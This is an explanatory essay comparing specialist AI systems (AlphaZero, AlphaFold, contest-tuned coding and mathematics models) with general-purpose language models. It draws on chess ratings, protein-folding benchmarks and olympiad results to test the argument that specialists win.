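People also supplied some of the breadth by picking the games, programming the rules and deciding how to represent the board. The general method made specialist programs easier to build, since nobody had to spend decades refining a scoring formula for each new game.

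AlphaZero used one algorithm to learn chess, shogi and Go without an obvious loss of strength. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change how good the position is for a player. AlphaZero didn't use this symmetry, because chess and shogi lack it, but it still beat AlphaGo Zero at Go. However, it beat an early version, and DeepMind eventually trained AlphaGo Zero for far longer. The match also doesn't test Armstrong's suggestion that a generalist might be much weaker than a specialist, because no single network had to play all three games.

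### Outside the board

AlphaGo sometimes won in ways that looked strange to people. Human players expected a strong program to build a visible lead in territory, but AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. According to a page from the Future of Life Institute, the two goals are not strongly correlated at this level of play, so AlphaGo gave up the visible lead.

AlphaGo, however, could not have made Yudkowsky's late-night phone call, no matter how well it played. The result of a real match depends on many things besides the stones, including the prize money and the car that took the player to the venue. AlphaGo had no information about any of these and no way to affect them. The Go version of AlphaZero is just as limited, since its only options are the 361 points on the board and a pass. Another year of training would improve its choices among those options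 but wouldn't add new ones. Nor would it learn that some opponents are people who need sleep, because that made no difference in any of its 21 million practice games.

Skill at Go also can't lead indirectly to the other abilities a Go program lacks. Bostrom's account of how a system could get from one skill to the rest starts with a talent for something like AI research or programming, and AlphaGo could not program. Go programs are therefore good evidence against the idea that every superhuman skill spreads to other fields. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky believed that, and Go programs don't test whether superhuman skill at programming would spread.

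### Language models at chess

Language models have the breadth that AlphaGo lacked. They can explain the rules of chess, discuss its history and write poems about it, but until recently they played it very badly. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, a public ranking, began in 2024 by testing models against a player that picks legal moves at random, and most could barely compete. They attempted illegal moves or failed to win within the 200-move limit.

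Models that reason at length before answering did better in 2025, though not by human standards at first. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated only one of its models, OpenAI's o3, above the average user of the website chess.com. The average was 611, while Magnus Carlsen, the top player there, had 2839. These are Elo ratings, which turn the gap between two players into a predicted score:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

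Here $d$ is the player's lead in rating points, and a draw counts as half a win. Equal players each expect to score 50 per cent, and a player 400 points ahead expects to score 91 per cent. Ratings are only comparable within one pool of players, so a chess.com rating can't be compared with one from elsewhere.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) rated newer models on the scale of another website, Lichess. Each model played 32 games against engines of various strengths.

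| Player | Estimated Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, limited to 3,000 positions per move | 2838 |
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Median FIDE master, two titles below grandmaster | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2201 |
| Stockfish, limited to 100 positions per move | 2085 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 1822 |

Gemini would score about 4.5 per cent against the median grandmaster, according to the formula. It plays slightly better than Stockfish limited to searching 100 positions per move. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat in 2017 searched that many in about a millionth of a second.

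*ChessArena* (2026) ran more than 800 games with 13 language models, and none beat Maia-1100, an engine that plays like a human amateur. Another leaderboard, recorded in April by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first with a rating of 1869. Performance varies with the opponents and the set-up, and later models may be stronger, but all these results are far below the level of a good engine.

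Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, suggests that language models play worse than engines because engines evaluate millions of positions per second, whereas language models depend more on recognising patterns, much as people do. Pattern recognition finds a reasonable move most of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues found that Gemini's first choice was a mistake in 11 per cent of 1,000 positions from human games. They count a move as a mistake if it cuts the expected win rate by at least 10 per cent compared with the best move. A strong opponent needs only one or two such mistakes to win.

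The type of network doesn't limit how well the models play. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a network with the design of Llama, Meta's family of language models, that reached an estimated rating of 2630 after training on chess. So developers could probably make a general-purpose model much better at the game if they cared enough. But a chess rating can't show whether the model would lose some of its other abilities in the process.

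### Adding an engine

All of the language-model ratings above are for models that choose their own moves. In 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for AI competitions, held a chess tournament for language models. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that o3 won, beating Grok by 4–0 in the final. It adds that, for the accompanying ranking, the models worked only with text, had no tools, and had no software to check whether their moves were legal.

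A language model that can consult an engine plays as well as the engine, but the model itself hasn't become any better at the game.

Bhaskar and colleagues built a closer combination, called Queen, which joins a small language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. The Leela network processes the position, and the language model turns what the network computes into a move and a written explanation. Queen is rated 2697, nearly as high as the median grandmaster. The Leela network alone is rated 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), so Queen loses almost 300 points by putting the engine's knowledge into words.

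The 514 in that headline is the rating of the language model without the engine network. Comparing it with 2697 is misleading, because Bhaskar and colleagues measured it after the first round of training on explanations, when the version with the network was rated only 1782. That is still far higher than 514. More surprisingly, a version that kept the network but skipped the preparatory lessons did as badly as the one without it. In those lessons, the language model answers questions such as which pieces attack a given square. This fits Armstrong's suspicion that specialists may be hard to connect, though here a few hundred thousand training steps solved most of the problem.

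A language model could also write a chess engine and then consult it. Its skill at chess would then come from its skill at programming, which is the indirect route that Bostrom describes. This should be easy to try in chess, because engine designs are public and a model can test its program by making it play. Gemini's 2201 measures how well it plays unaided, and may greatly underestimate how well it could play if it were able to write and run an engine. But that engine would be another narrow chess program, even if a general system had built it.

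### The conditions for narrow superhuman play

AlphaZero shows that a system can be superhuman without being general. Language models are much broader but can be much worse at a particular task, although some may be superhuman at others.

Generality and superhuman performance are also separable in practice for board games. An engine plays better than a general-purpose model and is far cheaper to run. A single game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost Bhaskar and colleagues more than $15. An engine is therefore the better choice for anyone who only wants good chess moves.

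But AlphaZero's method relies on conditions that board games meet unusually well. The rules are fixed, so the program can list every move and compute the exact position it leads to. Simulating a game takes little compute, so AlphaZero could play about 1,400 games of chess per second during training. And every game ends with a clear score, $z$, which the training formula needs to compare with the forecast.

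Running a company meets none of these conditions. Nobody can list the possible actions, a strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and people can disagree about whether it has succeeded. A chess player can also see the whole board, but Kelly points out that real-world decisions rarely come with perfect information. For this reason, Kaggle has added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing, to its tests.

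Developers might try to get round this by building a simulated market for the system to practise in. But a realistic simulation would have to predict how customers, rivals and regulators respond to moves that nobody has tried before. That takes broad knowledge of people, so the simulator would need much of the generality that the developers hoped to avoid.

Plenty of useful work is closer to chess than to running a company. Planning delivery routes, for example, has definite constraints and a measurable cost, and a computer can try millions of plans without sending out any vans. A specialized system could well be superhuman at this task with no information about what the parcels contain.

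## AlphaFold and the argument that specialists win

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the most famous specialist system outside games. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, use it as their main example to argue that AI researchers should pursue specialised superhuman performance instead of generality. When AlphaFold made its breakthrough in 2020, no general-purpose model could do anything comparable. Several can now attempt to predict protein shapes, so the argument can be tested.

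### How AlphaFold works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts how the biochemist Christian Anfinsen established that, under suitable conditions, the sequence of amino acids determines the shape. A computer could therefore, in principle, work out the shape from the sequence.

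The obvious way to predict a protein's structure is to simulate the forces between its atoms, but Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that this takes too much computation even for medium-sized proteins. The alternative is to infer the structure from how the protein has evolved. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein, and biologists can line these up in rows so that each column shows how one position has varied. If position 80 changes to a smaller amino acid whenever position 12 changes to a larger one, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, even though they are far apart in the chain. According to *Starting at Go*, all predictive algorithms now depend on such alignments.

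AlphaFold 2, the version that made the breakthrough, takes in the sequence, an alignment of related sequences and, where they exist, known structures of similar proteins, called templates. Its network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of positions, describing how the two lie relative to each other. It updates the entries three positions at a time, because the distances have to be consistent. If position 12 is close to position 80 and 80 is close to 95, 12 can't be far from 95. A final stage turns the table into coordinates, and the program feeds its result back in several times to refine it.

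Much of this is useful only for molecules. AlphaFold also learned from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of structures that laboratories had measured over decades, so it depended on human experiments, whereas AlphaZero did not need human games. But one important component, attention, is not specific to proteins. It is a method by which a network learns which parts of its input are relevant to which others, and it is also the basis of most language models.

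AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, small molecules and other partners. That makes it broader than AlphaFold 2, though all its tasks still concern the shapes of molecules.

### The blind test

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has compared prediction methods every two years since 1994. Laboratories supply the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, so research groups cannot look up the answers. The groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures (CASP, 2026).

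The main score for single proteins is

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted position is within $d$ ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the measured one when the two structures are superimposed as well as possible. A prediction with 70 per cent of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 90 within 2, 96 within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 89.

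The first AlphaFold won the CASP contest in 2018 by a small margin. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 averaged a score of 88 on 96 targets, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. Its predictions typically misplaced backbone atoms by about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that CASP targets are usually harder to predict than a recently solved structure chosen at random.

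Calling AlphaFold superhuman needs some care, because nobody predicts protein structures by eye. It beat all its competitors, which were research groups using their own software.

Progress since then has been uneven. CASP reports a large improvement in 2022 for complexes of several proteins, but signs of a plateau in 2024. Immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, were still a major area of failure. Proteins with few known relatives, including many from viruses, were another weak point. This is expected from AlphaFold's design, because an alignment of only a few sequences contains little evidence about which positions change together.

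### The leading systems in 2026

Specialists still lead in protein structure prediction. Kryshtafovych (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found that the large majority of methods in the 2024 round, especially the relatively successful ones, used some version of AlphaFold. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, wrote that EnsembleFold ranked first for single proteins and for immune complexes in the 2026 round, whose results came out in November. EnsembleFold runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of the structures they produce.

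*Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) concluded that, among individual models, AlphaFold 3 was still better at predicting protein structure than Boltz, an open-source rival. In May, Callaway and Naddaf reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (2026) that ESMFold2, a newer open-source model, had generated an atlas that greatly extends the range of proteins with predicted structures.

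The start-up SimpleX has gone further towards combining the two kinds of system. Its Tetra-1 alternates between language and protein structures as it reasons. According to Jiqizhixin's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质* (2026), it outperformed AlphaFold 3 and the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5.5 on structures without known relatives. But SimpleX built Tetra-1 for biology, so it is better described as a specialist that can use language than as a generalist.

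### How close general-purpose models come

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents, which are language models that can write and run programs, on targets from the 2024 round of CASP. The agents could not use other neural networks. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 on the GDT scale with access to databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 without it. With the databases, agents scored nearly as high as AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close template. On proteins with no template, they scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3.

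Some of these models were also trained on protein sequences, so general reasoning may not explain this result. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Fable 5.2 was right 54 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent of the time on shuffled copies of the same proteins. This gap of 45 percentage points measures how much the model has learned about real sequences. The strongest open specialist that Tu tested, ProGen3-3B, had a gap of 32.5 points, while the GPT and Gemini models, which are just as general as Fable 5.2, had gaps near zero. So a general-purpose model has overtaken open specialists at one protein task, apparently because its developers trained it on the same kind of data.

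Ouyang (2026) argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that general models mostly remember structures instead of working them out. Their dependence on templates fits that explanation. But AlphaFold also relies heavily on known relatives of a protein, so the contrast between them is smaller than it sounds.

General-purpose models have done better at some related tasks. OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins "using only reasoning and code", as quoted in Labomaru's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表* (2026). Oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計* (2026) and Ifeng's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) give the main results.

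| Task | General-purpose model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a required structural feature | 43.7% (internal OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Fitting a small molecule into a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Designing a small protein that binds to a target, tested in a laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |

The last row is a rough comparison because the figures come from separate experiments. Specialist models helped GPT-6.2 in that test by supplying amino acid sequences for its shapes and choosing which candidates to send to the laboratory. RFdiffusion has a newer version, so the first row doesn't show that OpenAI's model beats the best specialist available. Still, these results are evidence against a general rule that specialists win. Oaoage adds that predicting a whole structure from its sequence, AlphaFold's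 task, remains a weakness of the GPT-6 models.

### The four steps of the argument

Goldfeder and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Human ability is itself specialised, so it is not an example of true generality.
2. No learner is best on every problem, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem.
3. Resources are finite, so a system that covers more tasks has less to spend on each.
4. Tasks can interfere, so that learning one makes a system worse at another.

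They conclude that an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. They propose aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

If "general" refers to what a system could learn, the system Goldfeder and colleagues want is extremely general, because it could learn to beat people at everything they do. They refuse to call it general, but their objection is to the idea that one trained model should do everything at once.

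### General or universal?

The first step led to a public dispute in December 2025. LeCun had dismissed general intelligence, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, covers all computable environments, while Hassabis claims only that a brain with enough resources could learn any computable task.

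Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they are not confusing the two, because people have neither. They write that under real constraints people can deal with "only a tiny sliver of possible problems", and they argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

They are right that we can learn little about a system's actual performance from a capacity that requires unlimited resources. Even a cheap laptop could compute anything computable with unlimited time and memory. But their own point has no bearing on whether to build specialists, because AlphaFold, a language model and a human all handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The choice depends on how wide a range of useful problems one system can handle well, not on how many problems lie outside that range.

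### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The mathematicians David Wolpert and William Macready published a no-free-lunch theorem for optimisation in 1997, and a related result applies to learning from examples. For example, suppose a program is given three digits, each 0 or 1, and has to guess the fourth. After 0, 0, 0, a learner that continues patterns guesses 0, and one that breaks them guesses 1. Two of the 16 possible four-digit sequences begin with 0, 0, 0. One ends in 0 and the other in 1, so each learner is right once. The same is true of every other beginning. Averaged over all 16 sequences, both learners are right exactly half the time, and so is any other rule for guessing.

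The tie depends on giving all 16 sequences equal weight. If patterns continue in 90 per cent of the cases that arise, the first learner is right 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent.

Most of the problems that the theorem averages over have no pattern, and nobody will need to solve them. Real problems share structure. All proteins obey the same physics, which is why a network trained on some of them can predict others. Attention works on both sentences and amino acids, which suggests that even very different problems have something in common. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the theorem rules out a system that is best at everything, but it doesn't prevent one system from being excellent at just two problems, such as folding proteins and folding laundry. Armstrong found such theorems uninteresting for much the same reason.

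The no-free-lunch theorem also applies to specialists. AlphaFold would do no better than guessing if its accuracy were averaged over every conceivable relationship between sequences and shapes. It succeeds because its assumptions suit real proteins.

Goldfeder and colleagues draw that lesson too, and add that narrower assumptions allow better performance. But they also accept the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that methods which make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods based on human knowledge of a subject. They reconcile the two by saying that developers will need to know less and less about proteins, but that a system will still benefit from concentrating on them. The argument that specialists win therefore depends mostly on its third step.

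### Dividing a budget

Suppose the developers of a specialist spend 100 units of effort on task A. The developers of a generalist spend 50 on A and 50 on B, and a fraction $t$ of what the system learns from B also helps with A. The generalist's effective effort on A is

$$50 + 50t$$

which is less than 100 unless transfer is complete ($t = 1$). At equal budgets, dilution hurts. If the generalist has three times the budget, split in the same way, it has

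$$150 + 150t$$

and wins even if nothing transfers.

| Transfer from B to A | Generalist, 100 units | Generalist, 300 units | Specialist, 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = -0.5$ (interference) | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| $t = 0$ | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| $t = 0.5$ | 75 | 225 | 100 |
| $t = 1$ | 100 | 300 | 100 |

With the larger budget, the generalist loses only if $t$ is below −1/3, which means that learning B undoes more than a third of what it has learned about A.

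Real general-purpose models cover far more than two tasks. If a budget $B$ is split equally among $n$ tasks and each helps every other to the same degree, the effective effort on any one of them is

$$\frac{B}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)t\bigr)$$

With 1,000 tasks and no transfer, a generalist needs 100,000 units to match the specialist's 100. If 1 per cent of the units used on each task also count toward every other task, the generalist needs only about 9,100, because the small contributions from the other 999 tasks add up.

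These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to count effort in such units and $t$ would differ for every pair of tasks. The specialist's developers could also triple their own budget, and would then be ahead again unless transfer was complete. But the example shows that the dilution argument assumes similar budgets, which is often false. A company that sells one model to hundreds of millions of people can spend much more on it than a protein laboratory can on a specialist. Fable's lead over open protein models in Tu's test may be an example of this, though Anthropic's spending on that part of the training is not public.

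If measured protein structures are the scarce resource, a bigger computing budget will bring only limited gains for both specialist and general systems.

### Transfer and interference in protein models

Two experiments from November 2026 trained existing language models to fold proteins, and they illustrate both signs of $t$. *Calpha* (2026) connected a version of Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, to part of a specialist program called SimpleFold. The model learned to produce structures for single proteins, but its accuracy on a fairly small test of 350 general-knowledge and reasoning questions fell substantially, from 77.4 to 70.3 per cent.

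In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a chat model to fold proteins about as accurately as SimpleFold. Learning to fold also organised the model's internal representations around what proteins do, and the model achieved the best results so far on a standard test of predicting protein function. Learning one skill helped with another, although folding is much more closely related to predicting function than to general knowledge.

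Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with a shared structure can help each other, and that a generalist might match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each query to a different part of its network. Many large language models already do something like this. The qualification is sensible, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because anyone could say that a successful generalist must contain specialists. It also removes most of the claim's practical importance, since a model containing superhuman specialists in both protein folding and laundry folding is, to its user, both general and superhuman. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to have specialised parts of this kind.

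### Where one system ends and another begins

A general model doesn't need a specialist inside its own network if it can run one as a separate program. Jiqizhixin quotes Jumper, who led the development of AlphaFold with Hassabis, describing the problem as getting a superhuman structure predictor to work together with machines that can read science and reason about it a little.

Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and laboratory tests confirmed working designs for 14 of 15 targets. But it did so by running specialist programs that protein designers already use every day (Horsman, 2026, *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*). Its instructions, about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) long, explained which tools to use, when to use them and how to filter the results. Wilke (2026, *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design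 problem*) attributes the high success rate mainly to one of those tools, ESMFold2, which scored the designs. The instructions specified ESMFold2, so Claude didn't discover for itself that it was the best choice.

Claude, the specialists and the people who wrote the instructions therefore share the credit. Whether to count the tools as part of the system depends on the question. A drug company cares about what the whole combination can do, and by that standard Claude with its tools is a broad system with excellent protein skills. But a researcher asking whether training on many subjects harms performance at protein folding has to test Claude without the tools, because a test with them mostly measures ESMFold2.

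Specialists are often combinations too. EnsembleFold is made of several predictors, and its lead in 2026 came partly from choosing well among their answers. A language model can take over some work of this kind. *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction* (2026) describes an agent that searches for better ways to prepare the alignments for a structure predictor without changing the predictor.

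General models can also improve the specialists they use. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that an internal general-purpose model rewrote the code of more than 30 biology models in under four weeks and made them about four times faster on average. The faster programs work without Claude, so anyone can run these narrow tools and get some of the benefit of its general programming skill.

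*ReproBAIT* (2026) sets coding agents the harder task of building a program that designs amino acid sequences for a given protein shape. They have to train it from scratch on the data supplied, without downloading an existing tool or copying its code. An agent that succeeds has made its own specialist, which is the indirect route that Bostrom describes. The program is as narrow as any other protein tool, but the agent can build another when it needs a different skill.

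## Programming and mathematics contests: general methods against purpose-built systems

Specialist systems still lead at predicting protein structures, but they have lost much of their advantage in programming and mathematics contests. In 2024, engineers had adapted the leading systems to one contest or to formal proof. By 2026, a general-purpose model could earn full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and mathematicians were using such models to solve famous open problems. But developers train these models heavily on programming and mathematics, so breadth may not fully explain their success.

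### Two OpenAI systems on the 2024 olympiad problems

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary-school students. Contestants solve six problems worth 100 points each over two five-hour days. Each problem has several subtasks, so a slow or partial solution still earns points. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and only their best result on each subtask counts. About one in twelve contestants wins a gold medal.

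OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a purpose-built system, o1-ioi, with a later general-purpose model, o3. Both descend from OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts so that it makes more of them. OpenAI had used it to train a language model called o1 to reason at length before answering. To make o1-ioi, it continued this training with an emphasis on hard programming problems. Its engineers then designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit:

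1. The model writes 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It also writes code that generates 256 random test inputs, and more code to check that the inputs are valid.
3. The system runs every program on these inputs and groups programs that give identical outputs.
4. It scores each group, using the test results and a separate scoring function that OpenAI had trained to judge solutions. The engineers tuned this score on problems from earlier olympiads.
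5. It submits up to 50 programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

At the 2024 olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which put it at the 49th percentile. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360, so the model had written many good programs that the procedure failed to pick.

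OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning and used a much simpler procedure. For each problem, o3 wrote 1,024 programs from the full problem statement, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. They scored 395.64, enough for gold. During training, o3 had also developed its own way of checking its work, which replaced part of what the engineers had designed by hand. When a program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the outputs of the two.

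This fits Sutton's "bitter lesson", but o3, the generalist, had much more training than the specialist, so the comparison isn't fair. OpenAI's estimated ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, show the effect of each change more clearly.

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra programming training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
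| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialising o1 into o1-ioi raised its rating by 541 points, and o3, the next general-purpose model, scored another 510 points higher. A company that needs the best results now may therefore have good reason to specialise, even if it expects a general model to overtake its work within a year or so. Neither o1-ioi nor o3 was better than the best human programmers.

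### Beating the best human in 2026

In August 2026, Ultra-CC became the first AI system to outscore the top human contestant on a set of International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) problems. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) adapted it from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general-purpose model made by NVIDIA, and describe it in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*. Ultra-CC worked on the problems during the contest, under the same time and submission limits as the students, but it was not an official entrant and used up to 760 high-end chips.

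| | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Ultra-CC, contest-adapted live run | 535.4 |
| Ultra-CC, standard procedure, average of five later runs | 521.72 |
| Range of those five runs | 495.0 to 545.8 |
| Best human contestant | 498.27 |
| Gold threshold | 361.12 |

Xu Qiwen of China came first among nearly 400 human contestants, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ultra-CC's standard procedure scored higher than Xu on average, but the weakest of the five runs scored slightly lower.

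The standard procedure has five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and a selection rule picks ten that differ as much as possible. The contest's judging software scores the ten on each subtask. Before the next round, the model receives the best scores so far and three of the earlier programs. For the live run, Ficek and colleagues increased the last round to 1,000 programs and chose among them by running them on tests the model had written, much as o1-ioi had done.

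The live run scored about 14 points more than the average of the standard runs, but one standard run scored higher than the live run. A single live run is not enough to show that the changes helped.

It would be a mistake to conclude that a general system did as well as a specialised one. Ficek and colleagues call the standard procedure "general", but the model that used it was not. Ultra-CC had already been through several stages of contest training:

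- NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists about 3.5 million worked solutions to competitive-programming problems in the training data of the general-purpose model itself.
- Ficek and colleagues started from a version that NVIDIA had used to teach the general-purpose model to reason.
- They then trained this version on solutions that another language model had written to contest problems. Their collection contained 22,000 problems, and one version of Ultra-CC learned from 477,642 solutions.

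The difference between 535.4 and 521.72 therefore reflects only the last adaptations, and leaves open how much the earlier contest training contributed.

On the 2025 olympiad problems, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored about 273 points with a single attempt at each problem. Additional contest training raised this to 304, and the five-round procedure raised it to 502. Most of the improvement came from making many attempts and learning from the judge's feedback, not from the additional training. Ultra-CC became superhuman at the contest as a whole even though its single-attempt score was well below the 2025 gold threshold of 438.3.

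Specialisation made a much bigger difference to a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano. Contest training raised its single-attempt score from 130 to 291, which is higher than the score of the unadapted Ultra, even though Ultra uses about twenty times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at a time. But Ultra-CC had much less contest training than the specialised Nano and still beat it. Specialisation partly made up for a lack of size, but a strong general model was still a good starting point for a specialist.

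Ultra-CC, the specialist, trained on solutions by GLM-5.2, a general-purpose Chinese model, to prepare for the live run. After this training, it still scored lower than GLM-5.2 in single attempts on the 2025 problems, earning 59.4 per cent of the available points against 66.0 per cent. GLM-5.2 might also have beaten Xu if it had used the five-round procedure.

The performance of general-purpose models also depends on how people run them. Alarifi and Alam (2026), in *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 three past IOI problems, with a medium amount of reasoning and one submission per run. The model beat the average contestant on one problem and was below the level of gold medallists on all three.

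### From formal proofs to plain English

A computer can easily check a contest program by running it on test cases. Mathematical proofs are harder to check, so the early systems avoided the difficulty by working in artificial languages. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, introduced in 2024, combined a language model that suggested additions to a diagram with a program that deduced what followed from them. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program can verify every step. Liu (2026) observes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that such systems search a narrow space that people have fixed in advance and check every candidate automatically.

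AI systems for mathematics contests have become broader since 2024, and in 2025 the leading ones began to write proofs in ordinary language. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42.

| Date | System | Result | How general it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaGeometry | 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems | Geometry only |
| July 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Silver, one point short of gold | Geometry, and problems stated in Lean |
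| July 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | 35, gold | General-purpose reasoning model |
| July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35, gold | Version of Google's general-purpose model |
| July 2026 | Huawei's Xiaoyi agent | 42 | Contest agent built around a general model |
| July 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Large language model |
| July 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30, gold | A general-purpose model and two versions trained on proofs |
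| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Full marks, graded unofficially | General-purpose model in a coding agent |

The two perfect AI scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026 came from different kinds of system. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports the perfect score of dots-note-3.0, a model from the company behind the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, points out that Huawei's entry was a system its developers had optimised for contests. It turned problems into formal statements and could use algebra and geometry tools.

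The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of several models on the 2026 problems, both in their makers' ordinary coding agents and in a purpose-built agent called AutoFyn. Claude Fable 5 earned full marks in both, so it did not need the purpose-built agent. AutoFyn partly compensated for a weaker model by raising GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 points to 32.0, but none of the weaker models solved Problem 3 with either kind of agent.

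NVIDIA's result shows that extra training on proofs is not always enough. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) combined Nemotron 3 Ultra with two versions of it trained specially to write proofs. Their system scored 30, while Fable 5 solved every problem without a specialist version.

A drawback of writing proofs in ordinary language is that Lean cannot check them, so Moshkov and colleagues used language models as judges. These judges gave the submitted proofs a total of about 32 points, compared with the official 30, because they gave too much credit for Problems 3 and 6. A separate panel of AI judges made the same mistake, which suggests that such models tend to miss the same errors.

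A perfect score of 42 at the IMO does not by itself make an AI system superhuman, because people have also achieved it. Unsolved problems are a harder test.

### Open problems

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Liu, the model solved this geometry problem with a construction from algebraic number theory. AlphaGeometry could not have done that because it was limited to geometry. The result fits Yudkowsky's argument that generality makes approaches available that greater skill within one field would not. But the breadth that mattered was within mathematics, so the result doesn't show that a mathematical system also needs knowledge of other subjects.

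In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another internal model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The company soon withdrew three of them because of a sign error and revised fourteen. One result concerns Kakeya sets in four dimensions, which are shapes that contain a line segment in every direction.

Anthropic's models have also contributed to major results, with more human involvement. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns when a certain kind of polynomial function can be reversed. In November he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, found with Claude, is about 17 million lines of Lean code.

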